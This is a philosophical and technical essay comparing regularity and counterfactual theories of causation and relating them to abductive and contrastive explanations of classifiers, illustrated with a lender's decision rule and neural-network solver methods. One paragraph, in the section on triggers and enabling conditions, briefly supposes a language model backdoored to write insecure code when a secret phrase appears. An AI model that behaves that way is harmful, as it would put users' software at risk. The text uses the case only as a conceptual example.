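Graßhoff and May require the list of combinations to be minimally necessary. The list must cover every case in which the outcome occurs, and removing any combination must leave at least one of those cases uncovered.

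| Combination removed | Does the rest cover every departure? |
|---|---|
| M ∧ ¬X ∧ S | Yes, because T ∧ S is present whenever this combination is |
| T ∧ S | No, it misses days when the Manchester hooters fail at five |
| E | No, it misses days when something else sends the Londoners home |

The test removes the hooters, leaving L ↔ (T ∧ S) ∨ E. The lender's formula passes the same test unchanged, because A ∧ F does not cover Ana and A ∧ I ∧ D does not cover an applicant whose only bad mark is a default.

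The requirement also removes some coincidences. In *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation*, Baumgartner imagines that the Titanic's junior wireless operator lit the only Havana cigar of his life just before the ship hit the iceberg. Every time he lit a Havana, a shipwreck soon followed, so his lighting one is minimally sufficient for a shipwreck. But a full list of what sinks ships already includes icebergs, and the cigar accounts for no wreck that icebergs do not, so the requirement excludes it.

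These formulas also give causation a direction, because the causes determine the effect but not the reverse. A complete application with a default guarantees a refusal, but a refusal implies only that one of the two combinations was present.

Both results depend on the effect having at least two alternative causes. If the Manchester hooters sounded at five and at no other time, and the Londoners left at five and at no other time, then T, M and L would always occur together, so no formula could show which was the cause. Baumgartner accepts this limit and argues that the real world is always complicated enough to avoid it.

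### Adding more factors

A formula can lack redundancies simply because the investigator has left out a factor. Suppose she records the hooters, the equipment and the departures but not the time of day. M ∧ ¬X ∧ S then stays on her list, because T ∧ S is not there to replace it. She has a clue that something is missing, because on some days the Londoners leave when neither M ∧ ¬X ∧ S nor E is present. Once she adds the time of day, the hooters become redundant.

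Baumgartner builds this into his definition of a general cause, that is, a cause of outcomes of a certain kind. A factor is a general cause of an outcome if:

1. for some set of factors, it appears in a minimally necessary list of minimally sufficient conditions for the outcome;
2. it still appears in such a list whenever we add further suitable factors.

"Suitable" excludes artificial categories, as well as factors that are logically tied to, or parts of, factors already in the set. Nobody can check every possible addition, so claims about general causes in the world are always open to revision. Baumgartner regards this as a normal feature of causal research.

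An actual cause must also be connected to its effect by what Baumgartner calls an active causal route. This is a chain of factors in which each one, together with other conditions that were actually present, forms a minimally sufficient condition for the next. The chain must still hold when further factors are added.

Active routes deal with preemption. In the earlier example, an assassin is ready to shoot but holds fire on seeing a partner shoot:

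- Assassin shoots ↔ assassin is ready, and partner does not shoot
- Partner's bullet hits ↔ partner shoots
- Victim dies ↔ partner's bullet hits, or assassin shoots

We need to include the intermediate steps to distinguish this case from overdetermination. If we record only the two people and the death, the regularity is that the victim dies if and only if the partner shoots or the assassin is ready, which makes both people look like causes. The intermediate steps show that the assassin's readiness leads to a shot only if the partner does not shoot. The partner did shoot, so only the partner's shot is an actual cause, although the assassin's readiness is still a general cause of such deaths.

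The lender's rewritten program works in the same way. It stops as soon as it finds Ben's default, so it never checks his income and debt, and the causes of his refusal are the default and the completed form. Halpern's definition gives the same answer only if the investigator includes a variable for the income-and-debt check. Baumgartner's definition requires that variable, because a cause must remain a cause whenever suitable variables are added. This requirement settles which answer is right, but the investigator still has to discover that the check exists.

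She also has to know the order of the steps. If C stands for failing the income-and-debt check, two formulas without redundancies describe the rewritten program equally well: R ↔ (A ∧ F) ∨ (A ∧ C) and R ↔ (A ∧ F) ∨ (A ∧ I ∧ D). Only the first follows the program's steps, and Baumgartner acknowledges that regularities alone do not show which formula gives the direct causes. Someone who has the code can read the order there, but anyone else would need information about timing or further factors.

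### When an effect passes for a cause

In *Boolean Difference-Making* (2023), Baumgartner and Falk showed that even these requirements misclassify some effects as causes. They wanted a secure definition of a general cause for methods such as Coincidence Analysis, which search data for formulas of this kind.

Their example is a city with a wind farm and a nuclear plant. An alarm sounds if either is out of operation.

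- City has power ↔ (wind farm works ∧ wind blows) ∨ nuclear plant works
- Alarm sounds ↔ wind farm is down ∨ nuclear plant is down
- Nuclear plant works ↔ (wind farm is down ∧ city has power) ∨ alarm is silent

All three formulas are true and have no internal redundancies. If the wind farm is down and the city still has power, the nuclear plant must be supplying it. If the alarm is silent, both the wind farm and the plant must be working. But the third formula treats the city's power supply and the silent alarm as causes of the plant's operation, when they are its effects. Baumgartner and Falk generated causal structures at random and found the same problem in about 35 per cent of them.

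Their solution is to look for redundancy in the whole set of formulas. The third formula, for the nuclear plant, follows logically from the other two. It is the only one we can remove without losing information, which leaves the formulas for the power supply and the alarm. We therefore cannot establish the causes of one effect in isolation. If we left the wind out of the data, we could not write a complete formula for the power supply, and the misleading formula for the nuclear plant would no longer be redundant.

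Baumgartner and Falk also make explicit an assumption that earlier theories had needed without stating it. Suppose an outcome O occurs if exactly one of P and Q is present, or if both are present without Z. Two minimal formulas describe this:

- O ↔ (P ∧ ¬Q) ∨ (¬P ∧ Q) ∨ (P ∧ ¬Z)
- O ↔ (P ∧ ¬Q) ∨ (¬P ∧ Q) ∨ (Q ∧ ¬Z)

The formulas differ on whether the absence of Z works together with P or with Q, and observing these four factors could not show which is right. Baumgartner and Falk argue that the formulas cannot both be right, because neither P ∧ ¬Z nor Q ∧ ¬Z makes a difference of its own once the other is on the list. They therefore assume causal uniqueness, which means that a complete record of which combinations of factors occur corresponds to exactly one causal structure. In their example, adding a further factor leaves only one formula. Their theory would not apply to a world whose complete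 record was still ambiguous.

This assumption is plausible for power stations, where there are always more factors to measure. It is less plausible for a computer program whose only inputs are P, Q and Z. The rule treats P and Q alike, so it would be odd if only one of them worked together with the absence of Z. The only factors left to add are the program's own internal steps.

### Causation as inference

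Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, build on Baumgartner's formulas but replace active routes with a test of what follows from what. In outline, it works like this:

1. List the facts of the case and set aside just enough of them that the rest, together with the formulas, no longer guarantee the outcome.
2. Add the candidate cause to the remaining facts.
3. Work out what follows, reasoning only from causes to effects. If the outcome follows, the candidate is a cause.

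To test whether Ben's default was a cause of the refusal, we can set aside the default, the high debt and the refusal itself. The remaining facts, a complete application and a low income, do not guarantee a refusal, but they do once we add the default. We leave open whether Ben defaulted and then restore the fact that he did, whereas a counterfactual test would suppose that he did not.

The restriction in the third step matters for preemption. In the assassin's case, the only fact we can keep without guaranteeing the death is that the assassin did not shoot. If we add the partner's shot, the death follows. If we add the assassin's readiness, we could also infer the death, because an assassin who was ready but did not shoot must have had a partner who shot. But this inference goes backwards, from the fact that the assassin did not shoot to the reason for it. Andreas and Günther exclude such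 steps, so the readiness is not a cause.

Andreas and Günther disagree with Baumgartner about a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The drinker survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which has the same logical form as overdetermination. Baumgartner accepts that both the antidote and the absence of poison caused the survival. He suspects that people who disagree are thinking of what would make a good explanation. Andreas and Günther reject both as causes by adding a deviancy condition, which requires causes to depart from what is normal.

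### Reductive or applicable, but not both

The 2024 theory was meant to be reductive apart from its appeal to norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the same two philosophers then found that their theory and Baumgartner's can each be reductive or apply to the standard test cases, but not both.

The assassin example shows why, because one of its formulas states that the partner's bullet hits if and only if the partner shoots. The formula means the same with its two sides swapped, so it doesn't show that the shot caused the hit. Baumgartner's remedy is to add factors until the hit has a second possible cause. But he concluded that the partner's route was active and the assassin's was broken by assuming that the description was already complete. Under that assumption, there are no factors to add and the direction stays unknown. Without it, a missing factor might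 change his conclusion.

Baumgartner could reply that the theory is not meant for such miniature worlds. He argued in his 2013 paper that determinate causal relations exist only in complex worlds, and he had complained earlier, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, that most objections since Mackie concerned over-simplified regularities. This reply protects the definition, but philosophers compare theories of causation by what they imply about small examples, and a regularity theory can identify causes in those examples only by taking the direction of causation from another source.

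In their second theory of 2024, Andreas and Günther replace the two-way formulas with statements whose direction they take as given, much like the equations of a structural causal model. The theory therefore cannot explain causation in wholly non-causal terms. This matters little for a trained model, because nobody doubts that the program computes the refusal from the application and not the reverse.

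### How the verdicts compare

The table applies each account to three examples: Ben's refusal under the original program, the assassin's case, and the bottle that Suzy's rock breaks before Billy's can reach it. Philosophers, following Lewis, often call preemption "early" if something cuts off the backup before the effect occurs, and "late" if the effect itself cuts it off.

| Account | Ben's two grounds (overdetermination) | Assassin and partner (early preemption) | Suzy and Billy (late preemption) |
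|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither | neither | neither |
| Lewis, 1973 | neither | partner | neither |
| Halpern | both, as parts of joint causes | partner | Suzy |
| Mackie's INUS conditions | both | both, read literally | both, read literally |
| Baumgartner | both | partner | Suzy |
| Andreas and Günther | both | partner | Suzy |

Lewis counted one event as a cause of another if a chain of but-for dependences links them. The partner's shot therefore caused the victim's death. The death depended on the partner's bullet hitting, because by then the assassin had held fire, and the hit depended on the partner's shot. There is no such intermediate step between Suzy's throw and the bottle breaking, because Billy's rock would have struck the bottle if Suzy's had missed.

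Mackie's formula counts the assassin's readiness as a cause because it guarantees the death whoever shoots. Likewise, it counts Billy's throw as a cause because the throw guarantees the shattering. Michael Strevens argued in 2007 that Mackie's theory can avoid these results, but his own version replaces sufficiency with causal sufficiency, which makes it non-reductive.

Halpern's definition and the modern regularity theories agree on all three cases. In practice, both require the model to include a factor that shows whether the backup was cut off. They differ mainly in how they reach the verdict. To test Suzy's throw, Halpern supposes that neither rock hits, although Billy's would have hit if Suzy had not thrown. Baumgartner objects to relying on combinations of events that the causal structure rules out, and his theory uses only combinations that can occur.

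The choice of variables can change the result. Suppose a boulder breaks loose and rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. If we include separate variables for the boulder breaking loose and for its rolling towards the hiker, we can hold the rolling fixed and cancel the breaking loose. The hiker then has no warning, does not duck and dies, so Halpern's basic definition implies that the boulder's breaking loose caused the hiker to survive. This conclusion depends on a scenario in which the boulder rolls without having broken loose, which a ranking of normality might discount.

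On Andreas and Günther's theory, the hiker's ducking caused the survival and the boulder's breaking loose did not, as most people would expect. Baumgartner's theory also doesn't count the breaking loose as a cause, but in this small model it doesn't count the ducking as one either, because a hiker who always ducks in time survives whatever happens. If we add the possibility that the hiker fails to look up, survival is no longer guaranteed, and Baumgartner's theory then counts the ducking as a cause.

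## Can minimally sufficient conditions be computed for learned models?

We found the minimally sufficient conditions for the lender's rule by dropping features and checking a 16-row table. A model with 100 yes/no features would need a table too large for any computer to store, and a neural network has no short formula to simplify. Computer scientists have still found ways to compute such conditions, mostly without referring to philosophers' regularity theories.

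### Abductive explanations

In 2018 Shih, Choi and Darwiche used prime implicants to explain the decisions of Bayesian network classifiers. An implicant of a logical formula is a combination of values that guarantees the formula is true. It is prime if dropping any one of those values removes the guarantee. The lender's rule has two prime implicants, A ∧ F (a complete application with a recent default) and A ∧ I ∧ D (a complete application with low income and high debt). These are also its minimally sufficient conditions.

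Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva reached an equivalent definition in 2019 from the study of abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would account for it. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, prefers this version because it also covers models with more than two classes or with numerical outputs. Let v be the actual input and κ(v) the model's output. A set S of features is sufficient if

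κ(x) = κ(v) for every input x that matches v on the features in S.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set. Ana's refusal has one, {A, I, D}, and Ben's has two, {A, F} and {A, I, D}. Every member of these sets is at least an INUS condition of the refusal in Mackie's sense.

The definition does not depend on what would have happened if a rule had been overridden. De Lima and Lorini's *Model Checking Causality* makes this difference exact by expressing both abductive explanations and Halpern's actual causes in one logical language. Abductive explanations require only what follows from the causal rules as they stand, while actual causes also require an operation that replaces some of the rules, as an intervention does.

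### The deletion algorithm

The standard method for finding an abductive explanation relies on a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that there are none. It works as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value.
3. Ask the solver whether any input that matches the fixed features gets a different output.
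4. If there is one, fix the feature again. Otherwise leave it free.
5. Do the same for each of the other features. Those still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation.

For Ben, the algorithm might take the features in the order A, I, D, F.

| Feature freed | Can the output change? | Features fixed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | yes, if the form is incomplete | A, I, D, F |
| I | no | A, D, F |
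| D | no | A, F |
| F | yes, if there is no default and the debt is not high | A, F |

If it frees F first, it returns {A, I, D} instead.

One pass through the features is enough. Freeing more features can only give the output more ways to change, so a feature that had to stay fixed at one step cannot become unnecessary later. For Ben, the solver therefore runs four checks instead of examining all 16 sets of features. But each pass returns only one explanation, which depends on the order in which the features are tested. This explanation is minimal, because no feature can be removed from it, but it may not be the smallest.

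### Sets that can change the output

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the output while all the others keep their actual values. Ben's refusal has three: {A}, {F, I} and {F, D}.

Each of these sets shares at least one feature with {A, F} and at least one with {A, I, D}, and they are the smallest sets that do. The reverse is also true. The minimal sets that share a feature with each of {A}, {F, I} and {F, D} are {A, F} and {A, I, D}. This relationship holds for classifiers in general, and it has a short proof:

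- If a set of features misses some abductive explanation entirely, we can change everything in the set and the explanation still guarantees the output.
- If a set meets every abductive explanation, the features outside it contain none. They are therefore not sufficient, so some change within the set alters the output.

A program that has every explanation of one kind can therefore calculate all those of the other kind without running the model again. It also follows that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. Marques-Silva calls a feature relevant if it appears in either. If the model ignores an applicant's favourite colour, that feature appears in neither kind of explanation and is irrelevant.

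A feature that belongs to every abductive explanation passes the but-for test. It is a contrastive explanation by itself, so changing it alone can reverse the decision. In Ben's case, only the completed form passes.

### When contrastive explanations are actual causes

Ben's contrastive explanations are the same sets that, by Halpern's definition, were the actual causes of his refusal under the lender's original program. Kelly and Chockler prove that contrastive explanations and actual causes always match if no feature influences another and the causal model has no variables between the features and the output.

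As in Ben's case, witnesses (the variables held at their actual values) make no difference in such a model. Kelly and Chockler take this step from earlier work by Chockler and colleagues. Without witnesses, Halpern's definition requires a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output, which is the definition of a contrastive explanation.

This, together with the relationship between the two kinds of explanation, narrows the dispute between counterfactual and regularity accounts. For a model that computes its output directly from independent features, both accounts identify the same features as causes and differ only in how they group them. Halpern's definition groups features that must be changed together to prevent the outcome, while a regularity account groups features that together guarantee it.

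The match fails for the lender's rewritten program, under which the only actual causes in Ben's case are {A} and {F}. His abductive and contrastive explanations do not change, because the outputs are the same. A solver given only the program's input-output mapping will still report his income and debt as relevant.

*Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* proves a similar result about faulty equipment. A diagnosis is a set of components whose failure would make an unexpected observation possible. In the paper's example, an AND gate feeds an OR gate whose other input is 1, yet the circuit outputs 0. The only minimal diagnosis is a faulty OR gate. The causes of a malfunction are the members of its minimal diagnoses, under a definition of actual cause that lets one change other variables as well as the candidate. Engineers' established diagnostic methods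 could therefore help find causes of a classifier's output.

### Easy and hard models

The cost of the deletion algorithm depends on how hard the solver's question is, which varies greatly between types of model.

| Type of model | Finding one abductive explanation |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers, monotone classifiers | fast, even in the worst case |
| Decision lists, random forests, other collections of trees | hard in the worst case, though solvers often manage it |
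| Neural networks | difficult for all but small networks |

In a monotone classifier, raising a feature's value never lowers the output. The lender's rule is an example, and we can write it as a single sum in which the model refuses an application if

4A + I + D + 2F ≥ 6.

To find out whether Ben's default matters once A, I and D are fixed, we set F to the value that most favours approval. The sum is then 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6, so the refusal stands. If we also free income, the sum falls to 5 and approval becomes possible. One calculation covers the worst case, so we don't need a search.

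For a decision tree, the program checks whether any path to a different output is compatible with the fixed features. The path an input takes through the tree is often a poor explanation. Suppose a tree asks about A, I, D and F in that order, and an applicant has a complete form, a low income, acceptable debt and a default. Her path contains four answers, although {A, F} is sufficient. According to Marques-Silva, such a path can contain arbitrarily many superfluous features, so people cannot read minimal reasons directly off a tree.

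Marques-Silva also uses a small tree to criticise SHAP, which divides an output among the features. The tree has three features and always returns 1/2 when the first one is 1. For an input with that value, the only abductive explanation is the first feature, yet its exact SHAP score is 0, while the other two features score −0.0625 and −0.25. These scores are correct, because SHAP measures how the feature values move the output away from its average. But it would be badly mistaken to conclude from the zero that the first feature had no effect on the decision.

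Abductive explanations fix exact values, which makes them narrow. The explanation "your salary was $32,140" guarantees a refusal only for people with that salary. Researchers have therefore developed "inflated" explanations, which replace each value with the widest set of values found to preserve the guarantee. An explanation that allows any salary below some limit covers many more cases and is closer to a general rule.

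### How a solver reads a neural network

To use the deletion algorithm on a neural network, researchers translate the network into constraints. Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, describe the usual translation for networks built from a common type of neuron, which passes on its weighted sum if the sum is positive and otherwise returns 0. Each neuron becomes

weighted sum = x − s, with x ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0,

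where x is the neuron's output and s is the amount by which the sum falls below zero. A yes/no variable forces either x or s to be 0. The solver then looks for an input that satisfies all these constraints, matches the fixed features, and gives another class a score at least as high as the original one.

The yes/no variables make this slow, since each one can double the number of cases to consider. Queiroz and colleagues tried to remove some by splitting the range of a feature in half. Suppose a neuron computes −x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The sum ranges from −0.3 to 0.8. In the upper half of x₂'s range, from 0.35 to 0.5, the sum is never negative, so the neuron needs no yes/no variable there. The method treats a feature as unnecessary only if the solver finds no change of output in either half, so it gives the same guarantee as before.

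The tests used networks with 16 neurons in each hidden layer. The table gives the total time in seconds to explain a set of test cases, and the last column shows the effect of splitting three features chosen at random.

| Dataset (number of features) | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian (14) | 32 | 150 | 6,156 | 3,867 |
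| Heart-Statlog (13) | 10 | 70 | 3,318 | 1,974 |
| Hepatitis (19) | 4 | 16 | 463 | 626 |
| Auto (25) | 13 | 56 | 387 | 460 |
| Glass (9) | 6 | 39 | 218 | 171 |

Splitting cut computation time by up to 40 per cent but increased it on two of the five datasets. Depth has a much larger effect. On the Australian data, adding two layers of 16 neurons made explanations take almost 200 times as long.

In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) avoid some of the solver's work by calculating the range of values each neuron could take, layer by layer, as we did with the lender's sum. These ranges may be too wide, because the calculation ignores that neurons share inputs and cannot all reach their extremes together. But if the output stays the same even within these wide ranges, the feature being tested is certainly unnecessary. Otherwise, the solver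 checks the feature, using the ranges to narrow its search. This reduced explanation times by up to 89 per cent.

### A network translated into a causal model

Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, chose networks that are easier to translate. In a binary spiking network, each neuron either fires or doesn't at each moment, and the connections have only two or three possible strengths. Kar and colleagues built a structural causal model of the whole network by writing one logical equation for each neuron at each moment, and ran the deletion algorithm on that model.

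The networks classified handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels. For networks with 8 to 32 hidden neurons that distinguished three digits, a solver that used only logic took 6 to 11 hours on average to find an explanation. A solver that could also do arithmetic with whole numbers took 3 to 8 minutes. The explanations contained 98 to 214 pixels. For networks that recognised all ten digits, they contained 280 to 437 pixels, in some cases more than half the image.

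Kar and colleagues prove that an abductive explanation never includes a pixel that has no connection to the hidden layer. By contrast, an average of 47 per cent of the pixels that SHAP rated as relevant had no such connection and could not have affected the output. The share fell from 57 to 37 per cent as the number of samples rose from 10,000 to a million, so much of this error comes from estimating SHAP scores instead of calculating them exactly.

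The causal model includes the hidden neurons, but the explanations mention only pixels. Kar and colleagues leave to future work the search for actual causes and for conditions that pass the NESS test used in tort law. Their equations already contain the intermediate steps that such a search would need.

### Guarantees for small changes only

For larger networks, researchers have weakened the guarantee by letting each free pixel change only slightly, rather than take any value. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach and speeds it up by freeing many pixels at once.

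Ben's case shows why that is risky, since we can safely free either his default or his low income, but not both. FAME therefore estimates the most that each pixel could contribute to a rival label and adds up these estimates for the whole group. If the total is too small to change the label, it can safely free the group. It then recalculates the estimates, which become more precise as fewer pixels remain undecided, and tries again.

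The table compares FAME with VERIX+, the leading earlier method, on small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or traffic signs (GTSRB).

| Network | VERIX+: features kept | VERIX+: seconds | FAME: features kept | FAME: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 |
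| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 |

FAME was faster in all four cases and kept fewer features in three of them, although its sets are not strictly minimal. Its estimates are conservative, so it may keep features that an exact solver could free. Its set can still be smaller than a minimal one because a network may have several minimal sets of very different sizes.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a network with seven layers of trained weights that classifies colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated search took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 pixels on average, whereas a single round freed only 5 or 6. The paper also reports an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete method, which is hard to reconcile with the average of 476 because the extra steps should only free more pixels.

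Each free pixel in this test could change by at most 2/255 of its full range, which is barely visible. The result is therefore much weaker than a minimally sufficient condition in Mackie's sense, which must guarantee the outcome whatever the other factors are. If no changes this small would alter an image's label, the empty set is sufficient and the method gives no reason for the label. The method identifies what protects a decision from small disturbances, which is useful to an engineer but doesn't explain why the network classified the image as a frog.

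ReX scales to larger image networks by using a weaker test of sufficiency, checking the pixels it selects against only one background. Language models are far larger than any network for which researchers have computed exact abductive explanations.

### Settling for "usually"

An explanation with 400 pixels is too long for a person to understand, even if a solver can find it. One remedy is to require only that the features make the output probable. If all 16 possible applications are equally common, the minimal sets for Ben depend on the required probability of refusal.

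| Required probability | Minimal sets |
|---|---|
| 100% | {A, F}, {A, I, D} |
| 70% | {A, F}, {A, I}, {A, D} |
| 60% | {A} |

Five of the eight complete applications lead to refusal, so with a 60 per cent threshold the lender could tell Ben that it refused him because he completed the form. Shorter explanations are not always better. The probabilities also depend on how common each application is, so two lenders with the same model could give different explanations.

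The deletion algorithm is less reliable here too, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. Fixing only Ana's completed form makes refusal 62.5 per cent likely, but also fixing her lack of a default reduces this to 25 per cent. If the algorithm requires 60 per cent and tries to delete her features in the order I, D, A, F, it returns {A, I, D}, although {A} alone would be enough.

In 2021 David Watson and colleagues proposed measuring both the sufficiency and the necessity of a condition. Sufficiency is how often the outcome occurs when the condition is present, and necessity is how often the condition is present when the outcome occurs. Their method searches for all the minimal conditions that reach a chosen level of sufficiency. The user specifies which conditions to consider and how common different cases are.

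| Condition | Sufficiency for refusal | Necessity for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62.5% | 100% |
| F | 50% | 80% |
| A ∧ F | 100% | 80% |
| A ∧ I ∧ D | 100% | 40% |

The second column shows how many kinds of refusal each ground accounts for, which abductive explanations leave out. Both grounds are fully sufficient for refusal, but a complete application with a default accounts for four of the five kinds and the other ground for only two. Ben's application falls under both grounds.

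### Searching data instead of the model

Baumgartner's method, Coincidence Analysis, uses the same two measures under different names. It calls them consistency and coverage, and applies them to a table of observed cases. It has three main steps:

1. Find combinations of factors whose consistency reaches a chosen threshold, and remove redundant members from each.
2. Join these combinations with "or" until their coverage reaches a second threshold, and remove any combination that the list does not need.
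3. Repeat this for every factor that could be an effect, and fit the resulting formulas together.

From a table of all 16 applications, the method would recover R ↔ (A ∧ F) ∨ (A ∧ I ∧ D), with a consistency and coverage of 1. If the table had no column for defaults, A ∧ I ∧ D would still have a consistency of 1, but its coverage would be 0.4. Low coverage is therefore a sign that the investigator may have missed another cause. With thresholds below 1, the method can tolerate errors in the data, but it may accept a formula that is partly wrong.

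Several formulas may fit the records equally well. Suppose low income and high debt always occur together in the lender's records. Then (A ∧ F) ∨ (A ∧ I) and (A ∧ F) ∨ (A ∧ D) both fit perfectly, but neither is the lender's rule, which would look redundant in these records. An investigator with access to the model can resolve this by submitting an application with a low income and acceptable debt.

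More data would not remove every ambiguity. In Baumgartner and Falk's example, even a complete table did not settle whether the absence of Z worked together with P or with Q. For a case with P and Q but no Z, a solver would return both pairs as abductive explanations, because it finds every minimally sufficient condition without checking whether any is redundant given the others.

Coincidence Analysis is used mostly in fields such as public health and political science, and no published study appears to apply it to the outputs of a trained model. An investigator would have little reason to use it on a small model, since a solver gives exact answers and she can generate any case she likes. The method would be more useful to an outsider who has only a lender's past decisions and cannot query the model, though she would also be the least able to distinguish the model's rule from a pattern in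 who happened to apply.

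## Do regularity accounts separate triggers from enabling conditions any better?

A list of the causes of Ana's refusal includes her completed form (A), her low income (I) and her high debt (D), without distinguishing the form from the other two. The formula for all refusals (R), R ↔ (A ∧ I ∧ D) ∨ (A ∧ F), does distinguish it, because both routes to a refusal include a completed form, while low income, high debt and a recent default (F) each belong to only one. This is the best reason to think that regularity accounts could separate triggers from enabling conditions better than counterfactual accounts do.

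A regularity account suggests that an enabling condition belongs to every minimally sufficient condition for the outcome, while a triggering cause belongs to some but not all of them. By this definition, Ana's form enabled her refusal, and her income and debt triggered it. Ben's form enabled his refusal, and his default, income and debt triggered it. The but-for test gave nearly the opposite result for Ben, since only the form counted as a cause.

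The definition needs the formula for all refusals. Ana's own refusal has just one abductive explanation, {A, I, D}, so an explanation of her case alone would treat the three alike. A large model can have far too many minimally sufficient conditions to list, but a program doesn't need the list. A factor belongs to all of them exactly when the outcome never occurs without it:

- If the model never refuses an incomplete application, a combination of features that leaves A open cannot guarantee a refusal. Every sufficient combination therefore includes A.
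- If the model refuses even one incomplete application, we can drop features from that application until we reach a minimally sufficient condition, which will not include A.

A solver can therefore test the form by checking whether any incomplete application leads to a refusal. Enabling conditions in this sense are necessary conditions, as in Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird's theory of "cause" and "allow".

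### Where the definition fails

The definition treats I and D alike, which matters little in Ana's case because a loan officer would mention both. But suppose a forest burns if someone drops a cigarette on dry leaves or if lightning strikes. The cigarette and the leaves have the same role in that formula, though most people would say the cigarette started the fire and the leaves allowed it to spread.

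The definition also fails if only one event can set off the outcome. Suppose someone tampers with a language model so that it writes insecure code if and only if a user asks for code and the prompt contains a secret phrase. Security researchers would call the phrase the trigger. But the phrase belongs to the only minimally sufficient condition, so it counts as an enabling condition. If the attacker had planted a second phrase, the first would count as a trigger, even in conversations where the second never appears.

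Background conditions with substitutes cause the opposite error. If the lender also accepts paper forms (P), there are four routes to a refusal: A ∧ I ∧ D, P ∧ I ∧ D, A ∧ F and P ∧ F. The online form (A) is no longer in all of them, so it counts as a trigger. Every route includes either A or P, but that does not show that the forms are background conditions, because every route also includes either F or I, the two grounds for refusal. Someone has to add that the forms are two versions of the same thing, because the formula does not contain that information.

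### What a structural causal model already contains

A defender of counterfactual accounts can reply that the formula is only a rewritten version of the lender's structural equation, so a structural causal model contains the same information. An investigator could also set A to 0, run every combination of the other features and find no refusals.

The regularity account's advantage is therefore that it reports the conditions for all decisions of a given kind, whereas definitions of actual cause yield a list of causes for one decision. This helps someone who would otherwise receive only the list, but a counterfactual account could report the same conditions.

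A causal model can also contain information that the formula lacks. The lender's rewritten program never checks Ben's income or debt, but its formula is unchanged, so the definition would still count them as triggers. The definition works better as a second step, after we have found the actual causes, which for this program are the default and the form. We can then use the formula to classify the form as the enabling condition and the default as the trigger, as a loan officer would expect.

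### Mackie's causal field

Mackie removed background conditions before writing the formula, rather than trying to identify them from it. His 1974 book, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a causal field as "a background against which the causing goes on". If the field consists of people who were born and lived for a while, being born cannot be a cause of anyone's death, though it can be in a wider field.

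If the lender's field consists of complete applications, the formula shrinks to R ↔ (I ∧ D) ∨ F. A solver can apply this field by searching only complete applications, and Ana's abductive explanation becomes {I, D}. A field can even separate income from debt, but that separation comes from the person who chose the field. If a lender serves only people with high debt, the formula for complete applications is R ↔ I ∨ F, and the only cause of Ana's refusal in the formula is her low income.

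The choice of field can also hide the most important cause. Suppose the bank that rejects all women and checks only men's credit explains Alice's rejection within the field of female applicants. Every case in that field is a rejection, so the empty set of features is sufficient, and by this account nothing about Alice caused her rejection. An auditor might notice an empty explanation, but a field that removed race from a longer formula would be harder to spot.

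Star (2013), in *Generating Decision Structures and Causal Explanations For Decision Making*, a paper from the late 1980s that went online in 2013, used Mackie's ideas in a program that explains why plans fail. In its example, a firm launches a breakfast cereal that it expects to be profitable, and the cereal flops. Star divides the relevant facts into three groups:

- The field contains facts that are equally true of successful cereals, such as the number of competing brands.
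- The standing conditions are the tax rate and the rate at which the firm discounts future profits.
- The triggering cause is a lack of shelf space. The cereal got 10 inches, while successful ones had got four feet.

The standing conditions and the shelf space were each necessary for the failure in the circumstances. Star separates them by what the firm could control when it launched the cereal. The firm could not change the tax rate, and it used the same discount rate for all new products. A scientist running an experiment might divide the same facts differently.

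The program compares the calculation behind the forecast with the one behind the actual result. Almost every number differs between the two, so it reduces the numbers to a few broad values and looks for the fact that made the difference. This works only if someone has already marked the tax and discount rates as conditions that the program must leave alone, so the program relies on a person to separate triggers from enabling conditions.

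Ana had more control over whether she finished the form than over her income or debt, so control is also a poor guide in her case unless the field already excludes the form.

### Causes as departures from a norm

Andreas and Günther's deviancy condition requires causes to depart from a norm. It limits which facts we may set aside when testing whether a candidate cause makes the outcome guaranteed again.

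Andreas and Günther introduced their deviancy condition to handle the case of a bodyguard who puts an antidote into unpoisoned coffee. The antidote and the absence of poison each guarantee that the drinker survives, so we have to set both aside when testing whether either is a cause. The first version of the condition required the candidate cause, and every other fact we set aside that has no cause within the model, to be more deviant than its opposite. The absence of poison is normal, so neither it nor the antidote counts as a cause of the survival.

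An event usually counts as more deviant than its absence, but an absence counts as more deviant if it breaks a norm. If a neighbour promises to water a plant and doesn't, her failure is a cause of its death. A stranger also fails to water the plant, but he promised nothing, so his failure is not a cause.

Andreas and Günther then found a counterexample to their own condition. Suppose the assassin's mentor tells him not to poison the coffee, and the assassin always obeys. The absence of poison now has a cause within the model, so the condition applies instead to the mentor's instruction, which is an event and therefore deviant. The antidote therefore meets the condition and wrongly counts as a cause of the survival.

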